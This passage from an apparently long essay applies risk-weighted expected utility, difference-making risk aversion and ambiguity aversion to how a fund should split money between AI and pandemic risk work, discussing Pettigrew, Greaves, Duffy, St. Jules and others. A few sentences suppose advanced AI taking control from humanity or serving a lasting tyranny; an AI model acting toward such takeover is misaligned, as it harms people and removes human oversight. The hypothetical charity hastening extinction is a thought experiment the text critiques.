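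However, REU ranks outcomes by how good they are, and the outcomes here are that humanity survives or that it doesn't. A 70% chance of survival is a probability, not an outcome. Once the funder has combined the two ways of surviving into one total probability, REU gives no reason to care which timeline an extra percentage point of survival probability comes from. A funder who still wants to favour EARLY is averse to low odds of survival in themselves, which is a different attitude from the one Buchak's rule describes.

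### Adding a severe setback

Few people think that all survivors would be equally well off. A pandemic or nuclear war could leave humanity alive but much poorer for centuries. Take three outcomes, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.1 |
| Severe setback | 50 | 0.2 |
| Good future | 100 | 0.7 |

Moving a percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future adds 1 to expected value, twice the 0.5 gained by moving it from the setback.

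Under REU, the value of this world is 50*r*(0.9) + 50*r*(0.7), because there is a 0.9 chance of reaching at least the setback and a 0.7 chance of reaching the good future. Preventing extinction raises both probabilities, but preventing the setback raises only the second. When *r*(*p*) = *p*², a small rise in *p* increases *r*(*p*) by about 2*p* times that rise, which is 1.8 times the rise at 0.9 and 1.4 times at 0.7. A small reduction in the chance of extinction therefore counts (1.8 + 1.4)/1.4, or about 2.29, times as much as an equal reduction in the chance of the setback.

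An increase from 2 to 2.29 is fairly small. It changes a linear fund's choice only if the setback work removes between 2 and 2.29 points of risk for every point that the extinction work removes. Stronger risk aversion widens that range, and a cubic risk function raises the ratio to about 2.65. The ratio also rises if avoiding extinction is less likely to lead to a good future. If the setback had a probability of 0.5 and the good future only 0.4, the ratio under *p*² would be 3.25.

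REU still gives no reason to divide the budget. With linear returns, the probability of doing at least as well as any given outcome is a linear function of the AI share, *x*. A convex risk function turns each of these lines into a curve that bends upwards, and REU adds the curves together. The sum also bends upwards, so it is highest when AI work gets either everything or nothing. This holds for any number of outcomes, as long as the money changes their probabilities but not their values. Judging the fund by its own impact is different, because the money then changes how good each outcome is.

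The running example also has three outcomes if a LATE future is 1.5 times as valuable as an EARLY one. In that case, REU with *p*² lowers the threshold for AI work from 40% to about 37%, because surviving at all now matters slightly more than surviving into the better kind of future. The fund still switches its entire budget at a single threshold.

Diminishing returns do produce a split, but it moves with the forecast much as before. Suppose that AI work prevents extinction and other work prevents setbacks, each with square-root returns and the multipliers from the example. Keeping the weights of 2 and 2.29 fixed for simplicity, AI work would get these shares:

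| Probability of EARLY | AI share, expected value | AI share, REU with *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 96% |

Most of the increase from the earlier 75% comes from counting a setback as half as bad as extinction, which has nothing to do with risk aversion. REU adds one to three percentage points.

### Futures worse than extinction

Risk aversion can have a much larger effect if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making it a good one. He accepts how longtermists value outcomes but replaces expected utility with REU.

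His donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The "Happy Future Fund" reduces the risk of extinction, and the "Quiet End Foundation" works towards a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. In the happiest future, ten billion people live that way for a billion years, and the most miserable future is as bad as the happiest one is good. The table adds each outcome's weight under REU when the donor raises probabilities to the power of 1.5.

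| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

A gift to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their starting size, so work that prevents extinction also makes the miserable future slightly more likely.

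Under expected utility this hardly matters, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A gift to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred small children from a fatal illness, which would add about seven thousand years of life at a lower level of happiness.

REU reverses the ranking. The happy future is so improbable that the risk function cuts its weight to less than a three-hundredth of its probability, while the miserable future's weight rises to one and a half times its probability. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one, but it now has nearly five times the weight. In risk-weighted terms, a gift to the Happy Future Fund gains about 6 million units from the happy and middling futures but loses about 15 million from the miserable one. Doing nothing therefore ranks above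 that gift, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation ranks above both.

Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this result as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their view that only outcomes matter. He stays neutral on which conclusion to draw and doesn't recommend acting on the result. He also argues that morality requires even people who like risk to use a risk-averse rule, but the calculation doesn't depend on that claim.

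He tests the result by varying the inputs. With a power of 1.5, the ranking holds for any initial probability of extinction and for gifts that change that probability by between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100. It also holds under some changes to the values. Suppose art and science add to the value of the happy future, while the miserable future gets no worse. The Quiet End Foundation stays ahead unless this makes the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With a power of 1.6, it stays ahead even when the happy future is eight times as valuable.

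The result depends far more on the probabilities of the two extreme futures. With Pettigrew's other numbers, the ranking reverses at a power of about 1.4. But if the miserable future had a probability of 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, preventing extinction would rank higher at powers of 1.5, 2 and well beyond, because the gain from making the middling future more likely would outweigh the loss from the miserable one. A funder cannot use evidence to determine which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth.

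Pettigrew's conclusion also depends on combining moderate risk aversion with the belief that nearly all the possible value lies in a 1-in-100,000 chance. Suppose instead that humanity has an 88% chance of a good future, a 10% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of a future as bad as the good one is good. The bad future is far more likely here than in Pettigrew's model, yet a funder would have to raise probabilities to a power of about 36 before preventing extinction looked harmful. Somebody that cautious would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new birds at less than two billionths of one bird. A risk-averse funder who thinks survival would probably go well can therefore keep working to prevent extinction.

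### Making the worst futures less likely directly

Even with Pettigrew's numbers, his donor has a better option than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly to prevent whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. They argue that any probability taken from the miserable future is better moved to good or middling futures than to extinction. This is true whatever the donor's attitude to risk, because those futures are better than extinction.

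Their objection is stronger than it first appears. The Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 but lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion, so the increase is roughly ten million times the reduction. A direct programme would match that reduction by cutting the 1-in-10-million risk of the miserable future by one part in 100,000. With a power of 1.5, moving that probability from the miserable future to a middling one would add about 15 million risk-weighted units. The Quiet End Foundation adds about 9 million, because it also gives up some chance of the better futures.

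A defender of Pettigrew's argument could reply that dictatorships and atrocities may keep coming back, whereas extinction would prevent them permanently. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that such threats are hard to eliminate, but answer that humanity is very unlikely to end itself voluntarily, so any realistic attempt to cause extinction would involve something like a great war, extreme climate change or a reckless rush towards advanced AI. Each of these could leave survivors in a worse world, and advanced AI might take control from humanity without killing everyone.

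With Pettigrew's numbers, the plan would fail if even one ten-millionth of the probability that the donor tried to shift towards extinction went to the miserable future instead, because that would cancel the whole reduction in misery. Nobody could control the effects of a war or an AI disaster that precisely.

Pettigrew considers work to improve the quality of the future, but he assumes both charities can do it. At a power of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation. At 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until that work has made a happy future nearly ten times as likely relative to a miserable one. Both charities still change the risk of extinction, so the comparison leaves out a charity that spends all its money on preventing the miserable future. A risk-averse longtermist would have the most reason to support that charity.

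The direct approach still produces some strange results. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that REU can also count against waiting for new options. They imagine two planets whose civilisations share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100. An empty planet is worth 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble scores −2 for one planet, so the rule prefers an empty one. Humanity can end itself now or wait, and waiting gives it a 50% chance of finding a way to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well.

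Under REU, ending things now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting may prevent a gamble that the rule itself rejects. Waiting halves the chance of utopia on the other planet from 70% to 35%, which cuts its weight by three-quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12. The chance of dystopia also halves, but its weight falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. For similar reasons, someone who follows REU may turn down free information.

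This weakens the argument that a fund should pay to learn before it commits its budget. The argument still holds if survival and extinction are the only outcomes, because information that helps the fund raise the chance of survival always raises REU too. With more than two outcomes, learning may not raise a risk-averse fund's REU, so the fund has to check.

### What this means for AI and pandemic work

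If extinction is the only bad outcome, a percentage point of extinction risk counts the same whether it comes from AI or from a virus. If AI mainly threatens extinction and pandemics mostly threaten a setback, risk aversion gives AI work somewhat more weight. It would favor pandemic work instead if a fund were choosing between preventing engineered pandemics that could kill everyone and preventing AI accidents that humanity would survive.

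Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone leaves humanity with whatever mix of good futures and futures worse than extinction it would otherwise have had. The same is true of AI work that only stops an AI system from causing extinction. Other AI work tries to prevent a small group from using AI to hold power permanently, which directly reduces the chance of the worst futures. On Pettigrew's numbers, a moderately risk-averse funder would oppose work in either field that only prevented extinction, and would strongly support work against a lasting tyranny.

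With the less extreme probabilities of 88%, 10% and 2%, the difference is much smaller. Under expected value, shifting one percentage point of probability from the miserable future to the good one is worth 2.09 times as much as reducing the probability of extinction by one point. Under REU with *p*², it is worth 2.22 times as much. A fund that found the two kinds of work nearly equal would switch to preventing tyranny, but most others would keep their existing budgets.

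Some work on AI extinction risk could also make the worst futures more likely, for example by giving a dictator AI systems that reliably follow orders. With the same probabilities, a risk-neutral funder would support the work if less than 50% of the probability it moved away from extinction went to the miserable future. For the funder using *p*², the limit would be about 47%. A funder's estimate of this share could easily be wrong by more than three percentage points, so the estimate matters far more than the choice between the two rules.

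## Aversion to making no difference

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) gives the fund no reason to divide its budget when it is applied to the value of the whole world. It can give a strong reason when it is applied only to the value the fund adds, because the split then changes how much good the fund does in each state.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) measures the difference a person makes by how much better things turn out if they act than if they do nothing. A person has difference-making risk aversion if, when two options make the same difference on average, they prefer the one with the narrower spread. For example, they prefer making a certain amount of difference to taking a gamble with the same average.

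Wanting to make a difference in this sense isn't the same as wanting to do the good deed personally. In one of the paper's cases, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child drowning in a pond that has room for only one rescuer. Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps, and she pulls the child out. But if she had done nothing, Abdullah would have carried out a better rescue, so the difference she makes is negative.

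### Why splitting can look safer

Another of the paper's characters, Mustafa, has $1,000 to give and has narrowed his choice to two health charities. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative treats parasitic worms. He thinks both do a lot of good on average, and the malaria charity does slightly more. But he gives each a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run.

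To maximise expected value, Mustafa should give everything to the malaria charity. But if he splits the money, the chance that it does no good falls from 50% to perhaps 25%, because both charities would have to fail.

REU can reproduce this preference. Suppose each charity has a 50% chance of working, and one that works produces 2 units of good from Mustafa's whole gift or 1 unit from half of it. Giving to one charity offers an even chance of 0 or 2. If the charities succeed or fail independently, splitting offers a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 2. Both options average 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², giving to one charity scores 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, and splitting scores 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 1 = 0.625. Mustafa would still split his gift if one charity did more good than the other when it worked, as long as the difference was less than 50%.

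Buchak argues that a risk-avoidant donor who finds two charities equally promising should split a gift between them if the charities' successes are not perfectly correlated and the background is flat, meaning the world would be equally good in every state without the gift. In her example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 given to a charity adds either 1 or 2 to the total good.

The donor gains more by splitting when the charities are less likely to succeed together. If each charity has an even chance of success and *r*(*p*) = *p*², giving all $200 to one charity scores 2.5. An even split also scores 2.5 if the charities always succeed together, but 2.625 if they succeed independently and 3 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Buchak thinks opposed successes are fairly common. For instance, two research programmes on Alzheimer's disease might depend on rival theories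 of its cause.

The donor will accept a slightly lower average impact in order to hedge. But if one charity's results vary far more than the other's, a risk-averse donor may give everything to the steadier one.

For a donor who cares about the total good, the value of giving nothing usually varies with how the world turns out, and Buchak describes cases in which this uncertainty makes giving to a single charity a better hedge than splitting the money. If the donor cares instead about the difference their own money makes, the value of giving nothing is constant by definition, because doing nothing always makes a difference of zero.

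AI timelines look like an ideal case for her argument because EARLY and LATE can't both happen, and each kind of work is most effective in a different one. But whether the argument applies depends on what the fund counts as making a difference.

### Counting catastrophes averted

A fund might count only catastrophes that it actually averts. Splitting protects Mustafa from making no difference because either half of his gift can do some good by itself. It doesn't protect the fund in the same way, because an existential catastrophe is either averted or not, and a fund that divides its money still has a single chance of averting it.

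If EARLY has a probability of 0.5, the fund's chance of making a difference is 6 in 10,000 when all the money goes to AI work, and lower for any other split. The payoff is the same whenever the fund makes a difference, so even a very risk-averse fund should choose the split with the highest chance. It should therefore divide its budget as it would under expected value, whether returns are linear or diminishing.

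Risk aversion affects whether to fund existential-risk work at all. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 6-in-10,000 chance gets a weight of 3.6 in 10 million, about 1/1,700 of its probability.

Evie, another donor in the paper, faces an extreme version of this choice. She believes that donating $1,000 to prevent extinction has the highest expected value because preventing extinction is so valuable, even though her donation has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of making the difference. If she is averse to achieving nothing, she will give to a health charity instead. Aversion to bad worlds would less readily lead her to choose the health charity.

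### Counting improvements in the chance of survival

Alternatively, the fund might measure its success by how much it adds to the chance of survival in whichever state occurs. In hundredths of a percentage point, that is 1 + 9*x* in EARLY and 6 − 4*x* in LATE, where *x* is the share of the budget that goes to AI work. The two amounts are equal, at about 4.46, when *x* is 5/13, or about 38%.

REU gives extra weight to the state in which the fund does less good. That state is EARLY if AI work gets less than 5/13 of the money and LATE if it gets more, so the weights swap at 5/13.

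At a probability of 0.5, *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives the worse state a weight of 0.75 and the better one 0.25. Below 5/13, moving money to AI work raises the score at a rate of 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 4 = 5.75. Above 5/13, the rate is 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.75, so the score is highest at 5/13.

For other probabilities *p* of EARLY, the fund raises AI work's share of the budget to 5/13 if (1 − *p*)² is below 9/13, and raises it further only if *p*² is above 4/13. AI work therefore gets nothing if *p* is below about 0.17, 38% of the budget if *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.55, and the whole budget if *p* is higher.

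Within the range, this is a fixed share. The fund could lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.4, or even to 0.2, without changing its budget. But if the probability rises to 0.6, the fund gives everything to AI work. More risk aversion widens the range:

| Power to which the funder raises probabilities | Probabilities of EARLY at which AI work gets 38% |
|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | None, as the whole budget switches at 0.31 |
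| 1.5 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.12 to 0.68 |

At a probability of 0.5, the fund divides its money only if the power is above about 1.7. At 0.6, the power must be above about 2.3.

The split has an expected value of 4.46, which is 26% less than the 6 from giving everything to AI work. A $100 million fund that divided its budget this way would do as much good on average as a $74 million fund that spent it all on AI work.

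The fixed share also changes strangely with evidence about the grants. If AI work added 12 in EARLY instead of 10, its share at a probability of 0.5 would fall to 33%, because the fund would need less AI work to do equally well in both states. If AI work added more than 13, the fund would spend its whole budget on it. A fund using this rule would have to protect its budget from small changes in its impact estimates, which are probably no more reliable than its timelines.

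If returns diminish so that the effect of each kind of work grows with the square root of its share of the budget, AI work gets 28% at any probability between about 0.08 and 0.40, and more at higher probabilities.

The choice of REU matters too. A fund could instead give each extra unit of difference less value than the one before, for example by taking a logarithm, and then maximise the average. This table shows how much AI work would get:

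| Probability of EARLY | REU with *p*², linear returns | REU with *p*², square-root returns | Logarithm of the difference, linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 28% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 28% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 41% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 57% | 86% |

All three funders are averse to making little difference, but only REU with linear returns keeps the share the same at forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5. The share stays fixed because the weights change suddenly when the fund's worse state becomes its better one. A logarithm has no such jump, so the best split changes whenever the forecast does.

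Caution sacrifices less expected value when returns diminish. At a probability of 0.5 and with square-root returns, the REU fund gives AI work 41% of its budget, compared with 75% under expected-value maximization, but loses only about 6% of the attainable expected value.

### Long shots and the risk of doing harm

In the example, a grant can achieve little but can't make matters worse. Real grants can backfire, and difference-making risk aversion heavily penalizes that possibility. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines the effect of this aversion on existential-risk projects and compares them with health and animal charities.

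Duffy used three models of difference-making. One, difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU), which she developed with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's formula to the change that a grant causes. Another, weighted linear utility (WLU), gives bad results extra weight based on how bad they are, whereas DMREU bases the extra weight on their rank. In both models, an existential-risk grant does good only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

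The third model, expected difference made (EDM), also gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much a grant lowers that probability, so the model gives extra weight to the worst of a range of estimates, which makes it partly a model of ambiguity aversion. Duffy accepts that the right measure may lie between these approaches. For example, a grant might deserve credit if it was a necessary part of a series of projects that together averted a catastrophe.

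She modelled two kinds of existential-risk project. The "risky" kind has a higher expected effect than the "conservative" kind, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm. She ran each with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and again with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years (both 90% confidence intervals). She acknowledges that many of these inputs are guesses.

The scores below show the good done per $1,000 in powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

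| Project | Expected value | DMREU, moderate aversion | EDM, lower aversion | EDM, higher aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four existential-risk projects beat bednets under expected value but are worse than doing nothing under DMREU with moderate risk aversion. If the fund gets credit for reducing the probability of a catastrophe, the conservative projects still beat bednets at the higher level of aversion, while the risky ones are again worse than doing nothing. As with DMREU, a little aversion under WLU rules out the risky projects, and moderate aversion makes the conservative ones unattractive too.

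Mild risk aversion is enough to produce these results. Duffy describes a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. The gamble has the higher expected value if that chance is above 1%. By her calculation, someone who would take the gamble only if the chance were at least 3% would reject every existential-risk project in the study under DMREU.

If the funder's risk function is a power of *p*, a 3% requirement corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. The function *p*² would require a 10% chance. A fund cautious enough to hold 38% in AI work at a probability of 0.5 would therefore require a chance well above 3%, and could keep funding existential-risk work only if it counted improvements in the chance of survival as successes.

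An example shows why long shots do so badly. Suppose a grant has a 2-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one. It helps on average because success is twice as likely as harm. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the harm gets a weight of about 2 in 10,000, double its probability, while the success gets 4 in 100 million. Even with an exponent of 1.3, the harm gets about eight times as much weight as the success.

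Aversion to making no difference also affects choices within a field. In the study, lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as bednets. Low to moderate aversion cuts its value relative to bednets by at least half. Campaigns to free hens from cages do well in nearly every model, partly because they probably help very many animals.

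The study does not compare AI work with other existential-risk work, so a fund would first have to judge whether its AI or pandemic projects were more likely to fail or backfire. The answer could vary from grant to grant. Duffy also compares projects one at a time and assumes constant returns, so her results can't show how to divide a large budget.

### When a smaller risk to the donor is worse for the world

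Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as concern for how good the world is. Their simplest example is about what someone would hope for rather than what he would choose. Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he saves 6 people and 14 still die. If it is mild, he saves 2 people and 1 dies. Someone who cared only about his own contribution would hope for the severe landslide, even though more people die in it.

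The fund could have the same odd wish as Jon. If it puts everything into AI work, it adds 10 in EARLY and only 2 in LATE, so by its own measure it should hope for the more dangerous future. The wish would be harmless, since neither Jon nor the fund can choose which state occurs, but an aversion to making no difference can also lead to worse choices.

In a case called "Swap and sweeten", the toss of a fair coin determines how good the world will be:

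| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + *x* on tails. Anyone averse to making no difference will choose A if *x* is small enough. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A scores 10 and B scores (20 + *x*)/4, so they choose A whenever *x* is below 20. The paper gives a limit of 2.5 for someone whose utility is the square root of the difference they make, but its own figures also give 20 in that case.

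A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 20 + *x*. B stochastically dominates A because their lower outcomes are equal and B's higher outcome is better. If *x* is 19, the donor turns down an even chance of 10 or 39 for an even chance of 10 or 20, only because A guarantees that their own action makes a difference.

The fund's 38% share has the same flaw. At a probability of 0.5, it gives humanity about an 80.045% chance of survival, compared with 80.06% if everything went to AI work. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes, the option with the higher chance of survival stochastically dominates the other. The fund makes extinction slightly more likely so that its own contribution will be the same in both states.

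The other main objection concerns several donors acting at once. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe programme and a risky one. The safe programme saves 2 lives but does harm equivalent to losing *x* lives. The risky one saves either 4 lives or none, with even odds. If both choose the risky programme, exactly one of them will succeed.

With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the risky programme scores 1 and the safe one scores 2 − *x*, so both men choose the safe one if *x* is below 1. If *x* is 0.5, together they save the equivalent of 3 lives. If both had chosen the risky programme, they would certainly have saved 4.

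Greaves and colleagues use "strong collective defeat" for cases where people agree on the probabilities, yet every stable combination of their choices is worse for the world than some other combination they could have chosen. They prove that it can't happen to people who maximise expected utility with the same utilities and probabilities.

Benevolent people can also get a bad result if they misjudge what others will do or disagree about the facts. Two friends who want to have lunch together but can't communicate may go to different restaurants. The paper responds that mistaken beliefs cause such failures, whereas Rio and Renzo fail because of what they want.

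That distinction doesn't always hold, because two people who care only about the state of the world can also suffer strong collective defeat if one is more risk-averse than the other. The paper suggests that benevolence may require a particular attitude to risk, or that such people could agree on one, but acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive. The objection from stochastic dominance is stronger, because it applies to a single donor and requires no assumptions about anyone else.

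The Rio and Renzo case also fits AI timelines poorly, because all funders face the same state, EARLY or LATE. Two funds like the one in the example, each giving 38% to AI work, would together add about 8.9 in both states. No other division of their money would do better in both. The objection applies more when the risks differ between grants, as with rival research programmes. If every funder avoids programmes that may well fail, the group loses the successes some of those programmes would have produced.

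Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being averse to risk in what they achieve together. But it is hard to see why the group should include only the two of them. If it included everyone who might act, they would be close to caring about the world as a whole.

### Why somebody might still want to make a difference

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with these preferences want their lives to be meaningful. A donor who pays for bednets can expect to save children, while a donor who gives to prevent extinction will almost certainly change nothing. But they argue that if a donor hopes to find meaning in benevolence, it makes little sense to seek that meaning in a way that works against benevolence.

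Clatterbuck has explored other defences without claiming that any is decisive. One is that donors usually know more about the effect of their own gift than about how good the world will be overall, so concentrating on that effect might be a sensible way to do good. Parents similarly look after their own children first because they know what those children need.

This defence needs a safeguard against choosing dominated options. Clatterbuck points out that there is less danger when the background is independent of the gift's effects, because a rival then can't stochastically dominate an option if the rival's worst result is worse. The background isn't independent in Swap and sweeten, because B pays off on tails, when the world would otherwise be worse off. It isn't independent with AI timelines either, since AI work does the most good in EARLY, when the chance of survival is already lower.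 The fund therefore can't use this safeguard to defend its 38% share.

Clatterbuck also considers whether making a difference could be valuable in itself. People who object when a philanthropist spends millions on insects that probably feel nothing seem to think the money should have helped somebody. They are not worried about whether the philanthropist's own life has meaning. Spending all of humanity's resources on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen would also seem a tragic waste.

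Many people also think it matters whether an action caused a result. If two people drive home drunk and only one hits a child, most people blame that driver more, although both took the same risk. Perhaps a donor whose gift saves a life likewise deserves more credit than one whose equally promising gift does not.

This may justify some difference-making risk aversion, but it doesn't support the fixed 38% split. Someone who values being the actual cause of a good result will count catastrophes averted, which means the fund should give everything to the work most likely to avert one. The split appears only if a small increase in the chance of survival counts as a success even when it doesn't change the outcome. A funder who wants to keep the split has to defend that measure of success separately.

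Finally, Clatterbuck suggests that improvement may have value of its own. Many people would prefer a life that begins badly and gets better to another with the same total happiness. If the same is true of the world, a benevolent donor might care about the direction of change as well as the final result, but it is less clear why it should matter whose money brings about the improvement.

### Choosing what to compare with

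Anyone persuaded by these defences still has to decide what "doing nothing" means. St. Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to the attitude but doubts that a consequentialist, who judges options only by their results, can give inaction a special status.

He imagines a choice between acting and doing nothing, where each option carries a 50% chance of a tornado, but in opposite states of the world. Somebody averse to making a negative difference will prefer to do nothing, even though the risks are identical, because acting might cause a tornado that would not otherwise have happened. Almost any grant could have remote effects of this kind, so this aversion may very often favour doing nothing.

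The baseline could also be an existing plan, but St. Jules thinks this would make people too reluctant to change it, and the example supports this. If the fund compares every new budget with last year's, moving a tenth of the money to AI work adds 0.9 in EARLY and subtracts 0.4 in LATE. Moving a tenth away from AI work subtracts 0.9 in EARLY and adds 0.4 in LATE. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², both changes score below zero whenever the probability of EARLY is between about 0.17 and 0.55. In that range, the fund would keep last year's split whether it gave AI work 10%, 38% or 90%.

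The original fund gives AI work 38% in this same range. The fund can therefore arrive at almost any fixed share by choosing its baseline, and a board that merely disliked change could describe its budget as risk-averse.

One of several revisions St. Jules proposes is to score acting against doing nothing, then score doing nothing against acting, and subtract the second score from the first. For REU with *p*², the extra weight the two scores give to bad results cancels exactly, leaving twice the expected value. In the example, the fund would again give everything to AI work at a probability of 0.5.

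Another revision gives less than proportional weight to both very large gains and very large losses. This weakens the case for doing nothing, because unlikely disasters no longer dominate the calculation. The grants in the example can only help, so for the fund this revision works much like taking the logarithm of the difference made. Any split it produces would change with the forecast.

He also suggests sorting each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing the options, so that the worst result of acting is compared with the worst result of doing nothing. This rules out stochastically dominated choices. If the outcomes are survival and extinction, the fund would again put everything into AI work at a probability of 0.5. However, a donor again has to consider the state of the whole world, which removes some of the appeal of difference-making.

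Under the remaining proposals, inaction has no special status. A donor could compare each option with one chosen at random, or with every other option in turn. Under most of these proposals, the choice between two grants can depend on whether a third is available. Under some, the choice also depends on how the donor counts options, such as whether pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right are one option or two.

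A risk-averse rule that compares every option with every other can even favour long shots. Suppose that one grant saves a life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, so that both save one life on average. The long shot looks slightly worse when compared with the certain grant. But choosing the certain grant carries a one-in-a-million chance of saving almost a million fewer people than the long shot would have, and risk aversion magnifies that loss. Added together, the two comparisons favour the long shot. St. Jules concludes that a donor using such a rule might spend more on the far future, and less on helping people now, than one who maximised expected value.

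## Ambiguity aversion about AI timelines

Even a very wide forecast can give a single probability. Ord's forecast spans many decades but implies a probability of about 0.5 for EARLY. A funder who accepts that probability can calculate the expected value of every split of the budget.

An ambiguity-averse funder starts from a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose the funder consults several forecasters who put the probability of EARLY anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and finds no good reason to pick one of them or take the average. Every split then has a range of expected values, one for each probability in the set. Giving everything to AI work adds 0.036 percentage points to the chance of survival if the probability is 0.2, and 0.068 if it is 0.6. These ranges are invented, like the rest of the example.

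Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment about two urns shows why somebody might refuse to average. In the version given in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. The other holds 100 balls, each black or red, but nobody knows how many there are of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

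No single probability explains this. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think that less than half of the second urn is black. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on red, they must think that less than half of the second urn is red, and both can't be true.

### Three rules for a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider many possible mixtures for the second urn and judge each bet by the least favourable one. Under their worst-case rule, people calculate each option's expected value for every probability they consider possible, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% black, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn. Unlike maximin, which ignores probabilities, this rule uses whatever people know about them.

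Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One of the two most important is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. The mixture can be better because one option may do well where the other does badly, so this assumption allows for hedging.

The other assumption weakens a standard requirement of expected utility theory, that mixing two options with any third option, in the same proportion, should not change which of the two a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option has the same result in every state, because such an option can't hedge against anything. They prove that anyone who meets these conditions and a few routine ones chooses as if applying the worst-case rule to some set of probabilities.

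Buchak uses a less pessimistic rule called alpha-maximin, which weights an option's highest expected utility by alpha and its lowest by 1 minus alpha. In her beach example, if the weather forecasts disagree and the trip's expected utility could be anything from 3.3 to 4.7, an alpha of 0.25 makes the trip worth 3.65. An alpha of 0 gives the worst-case rule, and any alpha below 0.5 counts as ambiguity aversion.

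Both rules look only at the ends of the range. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses everything in between as well. The funder gives each probability in the set a weight, *μ*, for how credible it is, and scores an option by

*μ*₁*φ*(*EV*₁) + *μ*₂*φ*(*EV*₂) + … + *μ*ₙ*φ*(*EV*ₙ),

where *EV*₁ is the option's expected value under the first probability, and so on. If the function *φ* is a straight line, this is the same as averaging the probabilities, and ambiguity makes no difference. If *φ* flattens out as expected value rises, an unfavourable forecast lowers the score by more than an equally favourable one raises it.

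Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different answers, and has some view of how much to trust each expert. Their smooth model separates how much ambiguity the manager sees from how much the manager dislikes it. The worst-case rule does not separate the two, because a wide range could mean either that a funder knows little or that the funder is very cautious. The worst-case rule is the extreme case of the smooth model, in which the dislike of ambiguity is infinite.

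### When splitting reduces ambiguity

Risk aversion can favour splitting a gift between two charities whenever their successes aren't perfectly correlated. Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion can favour splitting only under the stricter condition that the two probabilities of success constrain each other.

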